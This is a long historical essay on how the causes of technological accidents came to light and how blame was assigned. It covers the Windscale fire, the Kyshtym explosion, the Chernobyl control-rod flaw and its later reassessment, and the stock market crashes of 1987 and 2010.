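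Recordings may also lead people to blame the operator, because they cover the period just before a crash, when pilots and drivers make their mistakes. The voice recorder at Habsheim held the last 30 minutes of cockpit sound, and Uber's car logged the seconds before the impact in great detail. Boeing chose to rely on one sensor years before the Lion Air crash, and Uber removed the second driver months before Tempe, so neither decision appears in any recording. Investigators learned of them from emails, company records and interviews. In 2018, when the recorder data was almost the only evidence available outside Boeing and the FAA, much of the discussion was about why the Lion Air pilots had not used two switches. Attention shifted towards Boeing during 2019, after a second crash and once Congress had obtained the company's documents.

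## Files opened later: Windscale, Kyshtym and Chernobyl

Congress obtained Boeing's internal documents within about a year of the first 737 MAX crash. After three nuclear accidents, the governments that held the important documents had reasons to keep them secret. The British government withheld its full report on the Windscale fire for thirty years, and the Soviet government concealed the Kyshtym explosion for nearly thirty-two. The delay over Chernobyl was shorter, about six and a half years, but harder to notice because Soviet officials disclosed a great deal within four months and left out a dangerous fault in the control rods.

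### Windscale: a published cause and a secret report

The two Windscale piles, on the coast of north-west England, were reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a block of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium sealed in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels and up a tall chimney. Neutrons from the uranium knocked the graphite's carbon atoms out of place, which stored energy that could later escape suddenly as heat. The operators therefore released this "Wigner energy" deliberately from time to time. They cut the airflow, warmed the graphite with the chain reaction, and let the escaping energy spread the heat through the pile.

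Operators at Windscale began releasing energy stored in the graphite of Pile No. 1 on 7 October 1957. The next morning the release seemed to be dying away, so they heated the pile again. On 10 October they found uranium on fire. Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, judged that about 120 channels were burning, and the next day his crew put the fire out with water, knowing that water might cause an explosion. Radioactive iodine had already reached the surrounding pastures, and the authorities banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

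Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry, was himself one of the heads of the British nuclear programme and the customer for Windscale's plutonium. The National Archives lists the deputy director of the Harwell atomic laboratory as a member of the committee, and the committee's secretary was also secretary of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which ran Windscale. Hansard (1957) records an MP asking for a further inquiry under a scientist less closely concerned with the work. When another MP proposed an independent committee for future accidents, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that all the real experts were employed in one way or another under the UKAEA. The Comet committee had the same difficulty finding independent experts.

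Penney's committee questioned 37 people and reported on 26 October, 16 days after the fire was discovered. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too rapidly, while parts of the pile were still getting hotter. The heating had probably burst one or more cans, and the exposed uranium had oxidised and started the fire. The committee couldn't entirely rule out that a cartridge of lithium and magnesium had failed first.

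On 8 November Macmillan told the Commons that he was anxious to give the country "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He published a white paper containing a less technical version of the committee's account, which the committee had prepared. He withheld the report itself on the grounds that it was a technical document about a defence installation.

The white paper was less harsh on the operators than people later remembered. Macmillan's introduction passed on the UKAEA's view that the causes were inadequate instruments and "faults of judgment by the operating staff". But the rest of the sentence, as read out in the Lords, attributed those faults to weaknesses of organisation (Hansard, 1957). This qualification was easily overlooked. Asked in a filmed interview whether people or equipment had failed, Penney told Reuters (1957) that both had, and spoke of "an error of judgment".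 Newspapers looked for culprits, and at least one man who had been absent throughout was named. Even a history of the fire in Nuclear Engineering International that is sympathetic to the operators repeats the charge of faulty judgment without mentioning the weaknesses of organisation.

In May 1986, twelve days after Chernobyl, an MP asked for a copy of the full report on the Windscale fire. The minister's answer in Hansard (1986) cites the old white papers. The government released the report in January 1988 under its thirty-year rule. The white paper had summarised the technical findings faithfully, so readers who expected a different cause were disappointed. But the report criticised the UKAEA's technical and organisational failings more severely than the white paper had, and it described the fire's danger more vividly. The committee had also found no evidence of the alleged unauthorised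 experiments, so keeping the report secret had helped a false rumour to persist.

Macmillan had privately praised the report for its honesty, "even ruthlessness", but feared that publishing it would shake public confidence in the nuclear programme. He was also seeking closer nuclear cooperation with the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that officials tried to recall every copy, yet shared information from the inquiry with an American atomic energy team. The UKAEA's secretary said in 1988 that the main worry had been how full disclosure would look to the Americans. It is less clear who pressed for secrecy. The Los Angeles Times reports that Macmillan ordered a rewrite after UKAEA members expressed concern, while Nuclear Engineering International reports that the UKAEA wanted the whole report published. Both accounts could be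 true if people within the UKAEA disagreed.

Penney had called the operators' second heating the primary cause, so opening the file did not clear them either. Their best defender was Lorna Arnold, the UKAEA's official historian, who thought the inquiry itself had treated them unfairly. The pile had too few instruments for a Wigner release, and the written guidance for this tricky operation was a memo of fewer than 100 words. Arnold concluded that an accident had become inevitable. Ronald Gausden, the manager in charge of the piles, later became Britain's chief nuclear inspector, which suggests that people inside the industry didn't blame the accident on his incompetence.

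### Kyshtym: an accident that officially had not happened

On 29 September 1957, eleven days before the Windscale fire was discovered, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals. Mayak was in a closed city that Soviet maps left out, so the accident was named after Kyshtym, a nearby town. The tank's cooling system had failed and the waste had dried out, leaving salts that exploded with the force of tens of tonnes of TNT. About 20 million curies of radioactive material escaped. Most of it fell close by, but a tenth drifted north-east and contaminated a strip about 300 kilometres long. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights. Over the next two years, the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of their villages, often without telling them why.

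Soviet officials had no trouble recognising the Kyshtym accident. People elsewhere had little chance to judge it, because almost nobody mentioned it until November 1976. That month Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, described the explosion in a few lines of a *New Scientist* article about dissident scientists. He had assumed that Western experts already knew about it.

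Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UKAEA, called the story rubbish. He argued that buried waste could not explode in the way Medvedev described. Medvedev did have some of the mechanism wrong, but that was a poor reason to conclude that there had been no explosion. Hill also chaired British Nuclear Fuels, which wanted to expand reprocessing at Windscale and would have to store waste of its own. The following month Lev Tumerman, a Soviet physicist who had emigrated to Israel, wrote to the *Jerusalem Post* about driving through the area in 1960. Road signs had told drivers to keep their windows closed and not to stop, and the villages were gone.

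Medvedev then set out to prove the case from Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had been publishing studies of how strontium-90 and caesium-137 moved through lakes, soil, plants and animals, with the location left out. In *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (1979) he worked out the location and date from details that the censors had let through:

- The contaminated lakes and land were far too large for a deliberate experiment. In one study the scientists had caught so many big fish that the lake must have covered several square kilometres.
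- The mixture of plants and animals matched the southern Urals, and one paper mentioned the Chelyabinsk region by name.
- Several papers stated how many years had passed since the contamination, and counting back led to 1957 or 1958.
- Strontium was much more plentiful than caesium, which pointed to chemically processed waste rather than a bomb or a burning reactor.

John Trabalka and colleagues at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee reviewed the same literature and reached much the same conclusion in *Science* in 1980. They also compared Soviet maps from before and after the accident and found that the names of about 30 small communities had disappeared. Diane Soran and Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, were more sceptical. In 1982 they attributed the contamination to years of careless practice rather than one big explosion. Mayak had poured waste into the Techa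 river for years, so they were partly right, but there had also been an explosion.

The papers containing the evidence had been in university libraries since the 1960s, but readers who didn't know about an accident had little reason to ask where the lakes were. Medvedev contributed the hypothesis as well as the proof. He could form the hypothesis because, as a radiobiologist in Moscow, he had known scientists who went to work at the site.

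The CIA had been receiving reports of an accident near Kyshtym since the end of the 1950s, according to files it released in 1977 after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of the reports were second-hand, and they gave conflicting accounts of what had blown up. Critics of nuclear power, including Ralph Nader, suspected that the agency had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. They may have been right, but intelligence agencies rarely publish what they learn about Soviet weapons plants, so the silence alone is weak evidence of that motive. Hill may well not have known about the CIA's reports.

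The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989 and soon afterwards gave a technical account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Medvedev had been right about the place, the date and the waste.

### How shutting down a reactor could raise its power

Chernobyl's Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a large reactor in which graphite slows the neutrons, making them much better at splitting uranium, and water carries away the heat. In most Western reactors water does both jobs, so the chain reaction dies down if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite keeps slowing the neutrons even if the water boils away, and the water's main effect on the reaction is to absorb some of them. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so boiling speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam and speeds it up further. This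 is the positive void effect ("voids" are steam bubbles).

Engineers measure such changes against β, the small share of neutrons, about half a per cent here, that emerge seconds late. Those late neutrons make a reactor controllable. If something adds more than one β, the chain reaction can grow without them, much faster than any control rod can move. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that losing all the water from an RBMK in its normal refuelling cycle adds 4 to 5β. The design documents had given this void effect as negative.

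At high power, hot fuel captures more neutrons, which compensates for the void effect. Below about 20% of full power, the void effect is stronger. Unit 4 was at about 6% on the night of the accident.

The control rods had a separate fault. Each had a section that absorbed neutrons and, hanging below it, 4.5 metres of graphite to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was raised. The core was 7 metres high, so when a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs neutrons and graphite hardly does, so the lower part of the core briefly became more reactive.

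The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to clear those 1.25 metres. One rod doing this had little effect, but on 26 April 1986 nearly all of them were fully withdrawn. The reactor had spent half a day at reduced power, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up inside it. The operators had pulled rods out to compensate.

The Chernobyl operators were about to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, had written the test programme and was in the control room. The test began at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and alarms for high and rapidly rising power registered at 01:23:43. Explosions destroyed the reactor a few seconds later.

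### What Soviet officials conceded in August 1986

Four months later, a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to about 500 foreign experts in Vienna. The delegation brought a long document, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), by the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy. The following week, the IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, wrote its own *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). This report, usually called INSAG-1, attributes the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" combined with reactor features that amplified them.

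In 1986, blame fell on the reactor's design as well as the operators. Two days before the meeting opened, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the Soviet document listed changes to all 21 similar reactors in use or under construction, including more and longer control rods, better automatic shutdown and richer fuel to weaken the void effect. One analyst associated with the IAEA said of the void effect, "This was what caused the accident." Others put human error first. INSAG-1 describes the void effect plainly and notes that the designers had trusted operators more than automatic safety circuits.

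The delegation did not explain that the shutdown system could itself raise the power. INSAG-1 says that having nearly all the rods out was a problem because it made a rapid shutdown impossible. That is true, but it makes the shutdown system sound merely too weak. The list of improvements included lengthening the rods, so an alert reader had a clue to the flaw but was not told the reason for the change.

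The omission was hard to suspect because the Soviet delegation had been so open about other things. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) describes the Soviet presentation as "very frank". INSAG found the explanation plausible and later acknowledged that it had not tried to develop alternatives.

Some outside analysts found the gap when they tried to reproduce the rise in power from the data released in Vienna. They calculated that the void effect alone was too small, so they looked for another mechanism and found one in the geometry of the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged it at another conference in Vienna in 1987. Medvedev's work with the ecology papers was similar, since in both cases published details did not fit the official story.

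Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later worked for the Soviet nuclear regulator, gives the fullest account of what Soviet scientists knew. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, the descending rods together with the void effect. The same institute then prepared Legasov's report. Steinberg says that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had also identified serious design errors that summer. He does not know why the account given in Vienna was different, but guesses that the ministry responsible for the reactor persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

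### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

The designers had been warned about both faults. In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged fuel and showed that the void effect could make power surge in one part of the core. According to Dyatlov, a commission recommended the next year that the designers reduce the void effect, change the rods and add a faster shutdown system. In 1983 staff starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the rods could increase reactivity. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes. Dyatlov says a new rod design existed by December 1984, but nobody had fitted it by April 1986.

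Secrecy explains only some of this. The Chernobyl staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident, and they could not learn from the operating manuals that a shutdown could raise the power. But the designer did send the plants a message about Ignalina, with a plan to stop operators from withdrawing the rods completely. Nobody imposed the restriction, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. This inaction looks much more like Babcock & Wilcox's neglect of the Davis-Besse warnings than like a cover-up.

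The operators could have avoided those conditions if they had known about them. Without that knowledge, pressing the shutdown button was the obvious way to make the reactor safe.

### The trial and the court's evidence room

In July 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each, and gave shorter terms to two other employees and an inspector from the state nuclear regulator. None of the designers stood trial with them. Dyatlov, who had received a very large dose of radiation, was released in October 1990 because of his health.

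By then Steinberg was leading a new investigation for the regulator. The Kurchatov Institute and the reactor's design bureau refused to give him the recorded data and the operators' logs, but he found them at the Supreme Court, because prosecutors had collected them for the trial. The material was radioactive, and the court kept it in a separate room, where its deputy chairman let Steinberg's team work and make copies. The team also obtained the plant computer's records, which specialists had decoded on a similar machine at another power station.

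So the prosecution of the staff had preserved much of the evidence that later undermined the case against them. Steinberg's commission reported in 1991 that the design had broken the Soviet Union's own safety rules, and it blamed the explosion on the rods and the void effect. Steinberg had spent his career on the operators' side of the industry, which might be a reason for caution. But a second report that year, signed by the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute, gave the same main causes. It is probably the stronger evidence, because organisations seldom invent faults in their own reactors.

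### What INSAG withdrew

INSAG published both Soviet reports in November 1992 with a revision of its own, INSAG-7. The group said that the balance had shifted towards the design, and it went back through the violations that it had accepted in 1986:

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
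| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident; leaving it off for so long still showed a poor attitude to safety |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | Protection at a lower water level still worked |
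| They left too few rods in the core | They did, and it was more dangerous than INSAG had understood |

INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly. They had planned the test for at least 700 megawatts, failed to reach that level, and carried on at 200 without stopping to think. They had also treated disabling safety systems as a minor matter. In INSAG's view, leaving nearly all the rods at the top would have weakened the shutdown even if their design had been sound. It called the designers' neglect of the known rod fault "reprehensible" and wrote that the crew had changed the test "most reprehensibly".

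### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov thought this was still unjust. In 1991 he had argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the design was "the sole reason" for the accident. In 1995, after INSAG-7 appeared, he published a detailed reply in the same magazine. He was a convicted man defending himself, but much of what he wrote can be checked.

Dyatlov's most important point concerns the 36 seconds between the start of the test and the pressing of the button. INSAG suggested that the slowing pumps had let steam build up and so helped to start the surge. Dyatlov answered that the water flow fell by only about 10% in that time, that the automatic controller coped, and that the power did not rise. He remembered a calm control room. Steinberg likewise says that there were no alarms before someone pressed the button. If they are right, the operators were shutting down a steady reactor at the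 end of a test, and properly designed rods would have stopped it, even if slowly. INSAG considered it uncertain what had started the surge, and added that it did not really matter whether the rods had been the final cause, since they could have been. That is reasonable for anyone trying to make reactors safer, but the question mattered a good deal to Dyatlov, who had been imprisoned for the accident.

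Dyatlov also had an answer about the rods left in the core. The rules required the crew to keep the equivalent of at least 15 in place, and the number had fallen to about eight. He cited a calculation that removing 25 rods increased the void effect by 0.5 percentage points, so removing seven would have added

0.5 × 7 ÷ 25 = 0.14 percentage points

to a void effect that was already between 2.5% and 3%. The missing rods had therefore made it worse by only about a twentieth.

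The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only one of the two ways the missing rods mattered. The other was their effect on the shutdown itself, for which *Three Decades after Chernobyl* (Muellner, 2019) reports figures from Steinberg's commission. With 30 rods' worth in the core, a shutdown reduced reactivity very quickly. With 15, it took six seconds to reduce reactivity by one β. With seven, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds. On those figures, the breach of the 15-rod rule may have turned a slow shutdown into an explosion. Dyatlov warned that 15 rods did not guarantee safety, and he may be right, since the result also depended on how power was distributed in the core.

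This makes the breach a likely cause of the accident, so Dyatlov's "sole reason" is too strong. How much to blame the breach is a separate question, because the crew had no continuous display of the figure. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it each time, and it had become unreliable by the time of the test. The operators knew the limit as a rule about keeping power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency system might work in reverse below it.

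Dyatlov is less convincing about changing the test. He said that he had chosen 700 megawatts for incidental reasons, partly because he had expected to check some safety valves first, and that 200 was enough and within the rules. That may all be true, but INSAG criticised him for changing a test on a reactor in an unusual state without anyone else reviewing the decision. Ignorance of the design fault doesn't excuse that, because a review is meant to catch dangers that the person in charge doesn't know about. It was a failing, though a much smaller one than reckless rule-breaking, and the designers, who knew about the fault, had far less excuse than the operators.

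### The persistence of the first account

Most people continued to accept INSAG-1's account of Chernobyl after INSAG-7 revised it. Muellner found that later writing on the accident rarely reflected the 1991 findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had finished its analyses by 1987, and had no accident of its own to make it reopen them. Muellner notes that a 2002 publication from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency still tended to blame human error and broken rules, ten years after INSAG had withdrawn several of the charges.

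Steinberg's explanation is partly that the world was watching in August 1986, whereas INSAG-7 circulated mainly among specialists. He also thinks the first story was easier to believe. In a letter published in 1990, Anatoly Aleksandrov, the former head of the Kurchatov Institute, compared the operators to a motorist who turns the wheel the wrong way and can hardly blame the car's designer. Steinberg instead compares the reactor to a car that speeds up when the driver brakes. His comparison fits the evidence better but is harder to believe, because people have never seen a car do that.

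The rod fault eventually reached a mass audience in 2019 through HBO's drama *Chernobyl*. The series explained fairly accurately how the shutdown had raised the reactor's power, but it still made Dyatlov the villain.

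## Transaction records and rival analyses: the crashes of 1987 and 2010

Economists still disagree about what caused the American stock market crashes of October 1987 and May 2010, even though the crashes were easy to notice from prices on screens around the world and regulators could demand a record of nearly every trade. The regulators had most of what they wanted within weeks or months, whereas after Chernobyl Steinberg had to search a court's evidence room for the records of one reactor.

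The technology was automated trading, much of it in futures. A stock index future is a contract whose value on a set date depends on an index such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large American companies. Trading one contract is quicker and cheaper than trading shares in all 500 companies. Market makers offer both to buy and to sell throughout the day, and earn the small gap between their two prices. Arbitrageurs keep the prices of futures and shares in line. If futures become cheap relative to shares, they buy futures and sell shares, so heavy selling of futures in Chicago also leads to selling of shares in New York.

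### Portfolio insurance

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, after losing more than 250 points in the previous three trading days. President Reagan set up an inquiry under the investment banker Nicholas Brady. It delivered its report, usually called the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), on 8 January, 81 days after the crash.

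The Task Force named two "triggers" from the week before the crash. The American trade deficit had come out about $1.5 billion worse than expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of Congress had proposed a tax change that would make takeovers less attractive. The Task Force thought that these events started the fall but that they could not account for its size. It attributed much of the rest to "mechanical, price-insensitive selling", above all by users of portfolio insurance.

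Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds to limit their losses. A fund used a computer model to work out how many shares to hold, fewer as the market fell and more as it rose, and its adviser usually made the change by trading futures. Under a typical model, a 10% fall in the market meant selling more than 20% of the shares. One fund can do this safely, but by October 1987 funds worth $60 billion to $90 billion were doing it.

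A simplified example shows the danger. Say that insured funds hold $60 billion of shares and sell 2% of them, or $1.2 billion, for every 1% that prices fall. Say also (this figure is invented) that $2.4 billion of selling pushes prices down by 1%. Bad news then lowers prices by 1%:

1. The funds sell $1.2 billion, which lowers prices by another 0.5%.
2. That makes them sell $0.6 billion more, which lowers prices by another 0.25%.
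3. The rounds go on shrinking, and prices end up 2% lower.

If each 1% fall sets off a further fall of *k*%, then

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

Here *k* is 0.5, so the selling doubles the fall. If some buyers become frightened and $1.33 billion of selling is enough to move prices by 1%, *k* rises to 0.9 and the fall is ten times as large as the news warranted. If *k* is 1 or more, prices keep falling until somebody changes their behaviour.

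The market had dropped 10% by the close on Friday 16 October, so the funds needed to sell at least $12 billion to follow their models. They had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

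On 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (quoted in Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

### The futures exchange's reply

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most index futures traded, appointed its own committee. In *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988) rejected most of the case against futures. Their arguments deserve an answer, even though the exchange had an obvious interest in that conclusion and one committee member, Myron Scholes, had helped devise the theory of option prices on which portfolio insurance rested.

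They first argued that other sellers were a much bigger source of pressure, because portfolio insurers' sales of futures on 19 October were equivalent to between 20% and 30% of all the shares sold on the New York Stock Exchange. Brady's staff had compared the insurers with other sellers in the futures market, leaving out market makers, and got about 40%. Both figures can be right, but neither is enough to establish how much the insurers contributed to the crash. In the example above, their effect depends on how far prices move when a little more selling arrives, and a fifth of the sales could be enough to exhaust the buyers.

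The committee's analysis of timing was better. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had pointed to three ten-minute intervals in which portfolio insurance and index arbitrage made up more than 60% of trading in S&P 500 shares. Miller and colleagues replied that exchanges record trades one after another, so a given group will account for nearly all the trading in some interval if the intervals are short enough. At their request, the exchange's staff compared price changes over every 15-minute interval on 19 and 20 October with trading by pension funds and by broker-dealers, and found no reliable relation.

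That test also has a weakness. If traders sold because they expected the insurers to sell later, prices would have fallen before the insurers' trades and the two would not have matched. The committee conceded that fear of such selling might have done at least as much harm as the selling itself. Its remedy was to tell the market sooner how much insurance selling was coming.

The committee also pointed out that prices fell just as far in many countries without portfolio insurance. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, though part of that fall was catching up with New York, because a storm had kept the London market closed on Friday. The foreign crashes are good evidence that a market can collapse without portfolio insurance, but weaker evidence that portfolio insurance did little harm in New York, since investors everywhere were watching American prices.

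The inquiries did agree that the most striking evidence against futures was partly an illusion. On Monday morning futures seemed to have plunged far below shares, which suggested that the crash had started in Chicago. But so many people wanted to sell that dealers in New York had not opened trading in many stocks. At 10 a.m., according to the SEC figures that Carlson gives, the stocks of 95 companies, making up 30% of the S&P 500's value, had still not traded, and the published index used Friday's prices for them. This also misled some arbitrageurs, who ordered sales of shares at what looked like a good price. When they found that the shares had sold for much less, they hurried to buy futures to cover themselves, which briefly lifted the market.

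Official bodies never settled on one view. The SEC's staff listed several ways in which portfolio insurance could have made the crash worse. The acting chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, told Congress that trading had not followed the pattern that a downward spiral would require. *October 19* (Grundfest, 1988), by Joseph Grundfest, then an SEC commissioner, lists several studies from the CFTC alone. Five years after the crash, the spiral was still not an accepted cause, although the Boston Federal Reserve's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes this "Cascade Theory" as perhaps the most widely held view.

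A more basic doubt was whether the technology had failed at all. Prices before the crash had been very high by historical standards, and the Dow did not regain its August 1987 peak until 1989. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because investors decided that shares were worth less. The right price is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the fall this explains.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

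That doubt hardly arose in 2010, because prices recovered within minutes. The SEC and CFTC recognised the event within a few hours, announcing the same day that they were reviewing that afternoon's "unusual trading activity" (SEC, 2010).

By 2010 most trading was electronic. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within thousandths of a second and seldom hold anything for long, did much of it. The centre of events was the E-mini, a small futures contract on the S&P 500. Buyers and sellers of shares could follow the same index through SPY, a fund that trades like a share. Greece's debts had worried investors all day, and the main indices were already down more than 4%. The course of the next half hour, in New York time, was roughly this:

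| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:40 | Orders to buy E-minis, about 100,000 contracts that morning, are down to 15,000 |
| 2:42 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:44 | Prices of the E-mini and SPY start to come apart |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes; the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
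| 2:46 to 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fall from $39.98 to one cent |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most prices have recovered |

Accenture's share price had recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. An Apple share sold for nearly $100,000. Such extreme prices came from placeholder quotes, which market makers posted when they had to quote a price but did not want to trade.

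The first popular explanation was that a trader had mistyped an order for Procter & Gamble shares, entering billions instead of millions. This rumour reached television that afternoon, but investigators found no evidence of it. People then suspected high-frequency traders. In a survey in June, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributors, according to slides on *The Flash Crash*, research by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors.

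CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after the crash, with facts but no real explanation. The CFTC could assemble the futures data within a few weeks because the E-mini trades on a single exchange. But shares traded on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reports that a dedicated SEC team needed three months, until the middle of August, to put the share data into one database. People who knew the systems warned the team that nobody could reconstruct events down to the millisecond, so the team mostly analysed them minute by minute.

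The SEC also interviewed the firms that had stopped trading, three or four a day at the peak. The firms said prices had moved so fast that they could not tell a real crash from faulty data, whereas Berman's colleagues had expected complaints about particular exchange rules. The firms stopped because they could not trade on faulty data and did not much want to trade in a real crash. Procter & Gamble's share price was down 23% at one moment and 36% a minute later because nobody in the market had bid another $25 million or so for the shares.

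### The 75,000 contracts

CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the two agencies' final report to 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash. The final report began its account with the large sale. The seller, which it did not name, was Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas that wanted to protect its investments against a further fall. The 75,000 contracts were worth $4.1 billion. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a more careful mixture of methods.

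Such a rule is flawed because volume does not show how many people want to buy contracts and keep them. According to the report, high-frequency traders began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A program that sells 9% of the volume would respond to that trading by selling about 2,400 more contracts, with hardly any new buyers to take them.

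Daly pointed out in *The Telltale Trade* that this was nearly the opposite of what most people had assumed. The sale came from an ordinary investment company with a crude program, not from the fast traders. Chilton (2010), one of the CFTC's own commissioners, read the report more broadly. He concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" and stressed how nervous the market already was.

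The futures exchange objected at once. In a statement of 1 October the CME Group (2010) argued that:

- the order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million contracts;
- the program made more than half of its sales while prices were rising again;
- the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes;
- other traders did not know how large the whole order was.

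The comparison with the day's volume is misleading, because most of those 5.7 million contracts were not available to absorb a sale at 2:32. By mid-afternoon, the buy orders in the market totalled fewer than 50,000 contracts, so the sell order was larger than all of them combined. The points about timing are more serious, and they closely resemble the argument the exchange's committee made about portfolio insurance in 1987.

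Berman answered that the investigators had known about the timing since May and had at first been reluctant to blame the order because of it. They changed their minds after the CFTC studied how other traders had reacted. The order's effect took several minutes to spread, because traders who bought from the program soon wanted to sell. This explanation is plausible, and the report's figures support it to some extent. Between 2:32 and 2:45 long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and Waddell & Reed alone sold about 35,000. Without its sales, the imbalance disappears. But this calculation relies on the uncheckable assumption that everyone else would have traded in the same way without the order.

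Nanex, a small market-data company in Illinois, raised a different objection after obtaining a record of Waddell & Reed's trades. It argued that the program had mostly placed its orders slightly above the current price and waited for buyers, which puts little downward pressure on the price. It said the steep fall began when faster traders suddenly sold what they had bought. Nanex also found that some share quotations from New York had been delayed, and suspected that surges of orders had overloaded the systems. Berman reported that the SEC's analysis did not support the theory that these surges had driven the market down.

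The dispute between the agencies and Nanex is partly about words. Both thought that fast traders bought the contracts from Waddell & Reed and then sold them aggressively. The agencies blamed Waddell & Reed for supplying the contracts, while Nanex blamed the traders for reselling them.

### Three studies of the same records

Kirilenko and co-authors, some of whom had worked on the official inquiry, used confidential CFTC records that showed which account had made each trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour into groups such as high-frequency traders (only 16 accounts), slower market makers, and long-term buyers and sellers. They compared 6 May with the three days before it.

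The main result of *The Flash Crash* is that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded in the same way as on calmer days. They bought and sold a great deal, held little, and quickly got rid of anything they had accumulated. If these firms behaved normally and still made the crash worse, the danger was present on ordinary days as well. The study found that their speed imposed costs on slower market makers, who therefore held too little in reserve to absorb a very large order.

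Kirilenko's team looked at completed trades. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), an economist, a lawyer and an astronomer, later bought data on the orders themselves, including those that were never filled, and analysed them millisecond by millisecond in *The Flash Crash*. Grundfest is the former SEC commissioner who had compiled the 1987 bibliography. They concluded that unsettled market conditions and the large, badly executed sale were enough to explain the crash.

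Researchers simulated a market with two high-frequency traders and one participant representing everybody else. The high-frequency traders sold immediately if the price had dropped by at least two steps over the last two periods. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 100 times and counted how often prices fell or rose by 5% within about a minute.

| Share of activity by everybody else | Crashes in 100 runs, balanced market | Crashes in 100 runs, extra selling |
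|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |

The extra selling, which represented Waddell & Reed's selling, made crashes more frequent at each of these levels, but it mattered less as ordinary traders withdrew. When they made up 70% of activity, half of the crashes with extra selling would probably not have happened without it. At 50%, that share dropped to less than a quarter, because the simulated market was likely to crash anyway. The researchers chose the fast traders' rule because it would produce this kind of spiral, so the simulation shows only that their account is possible.

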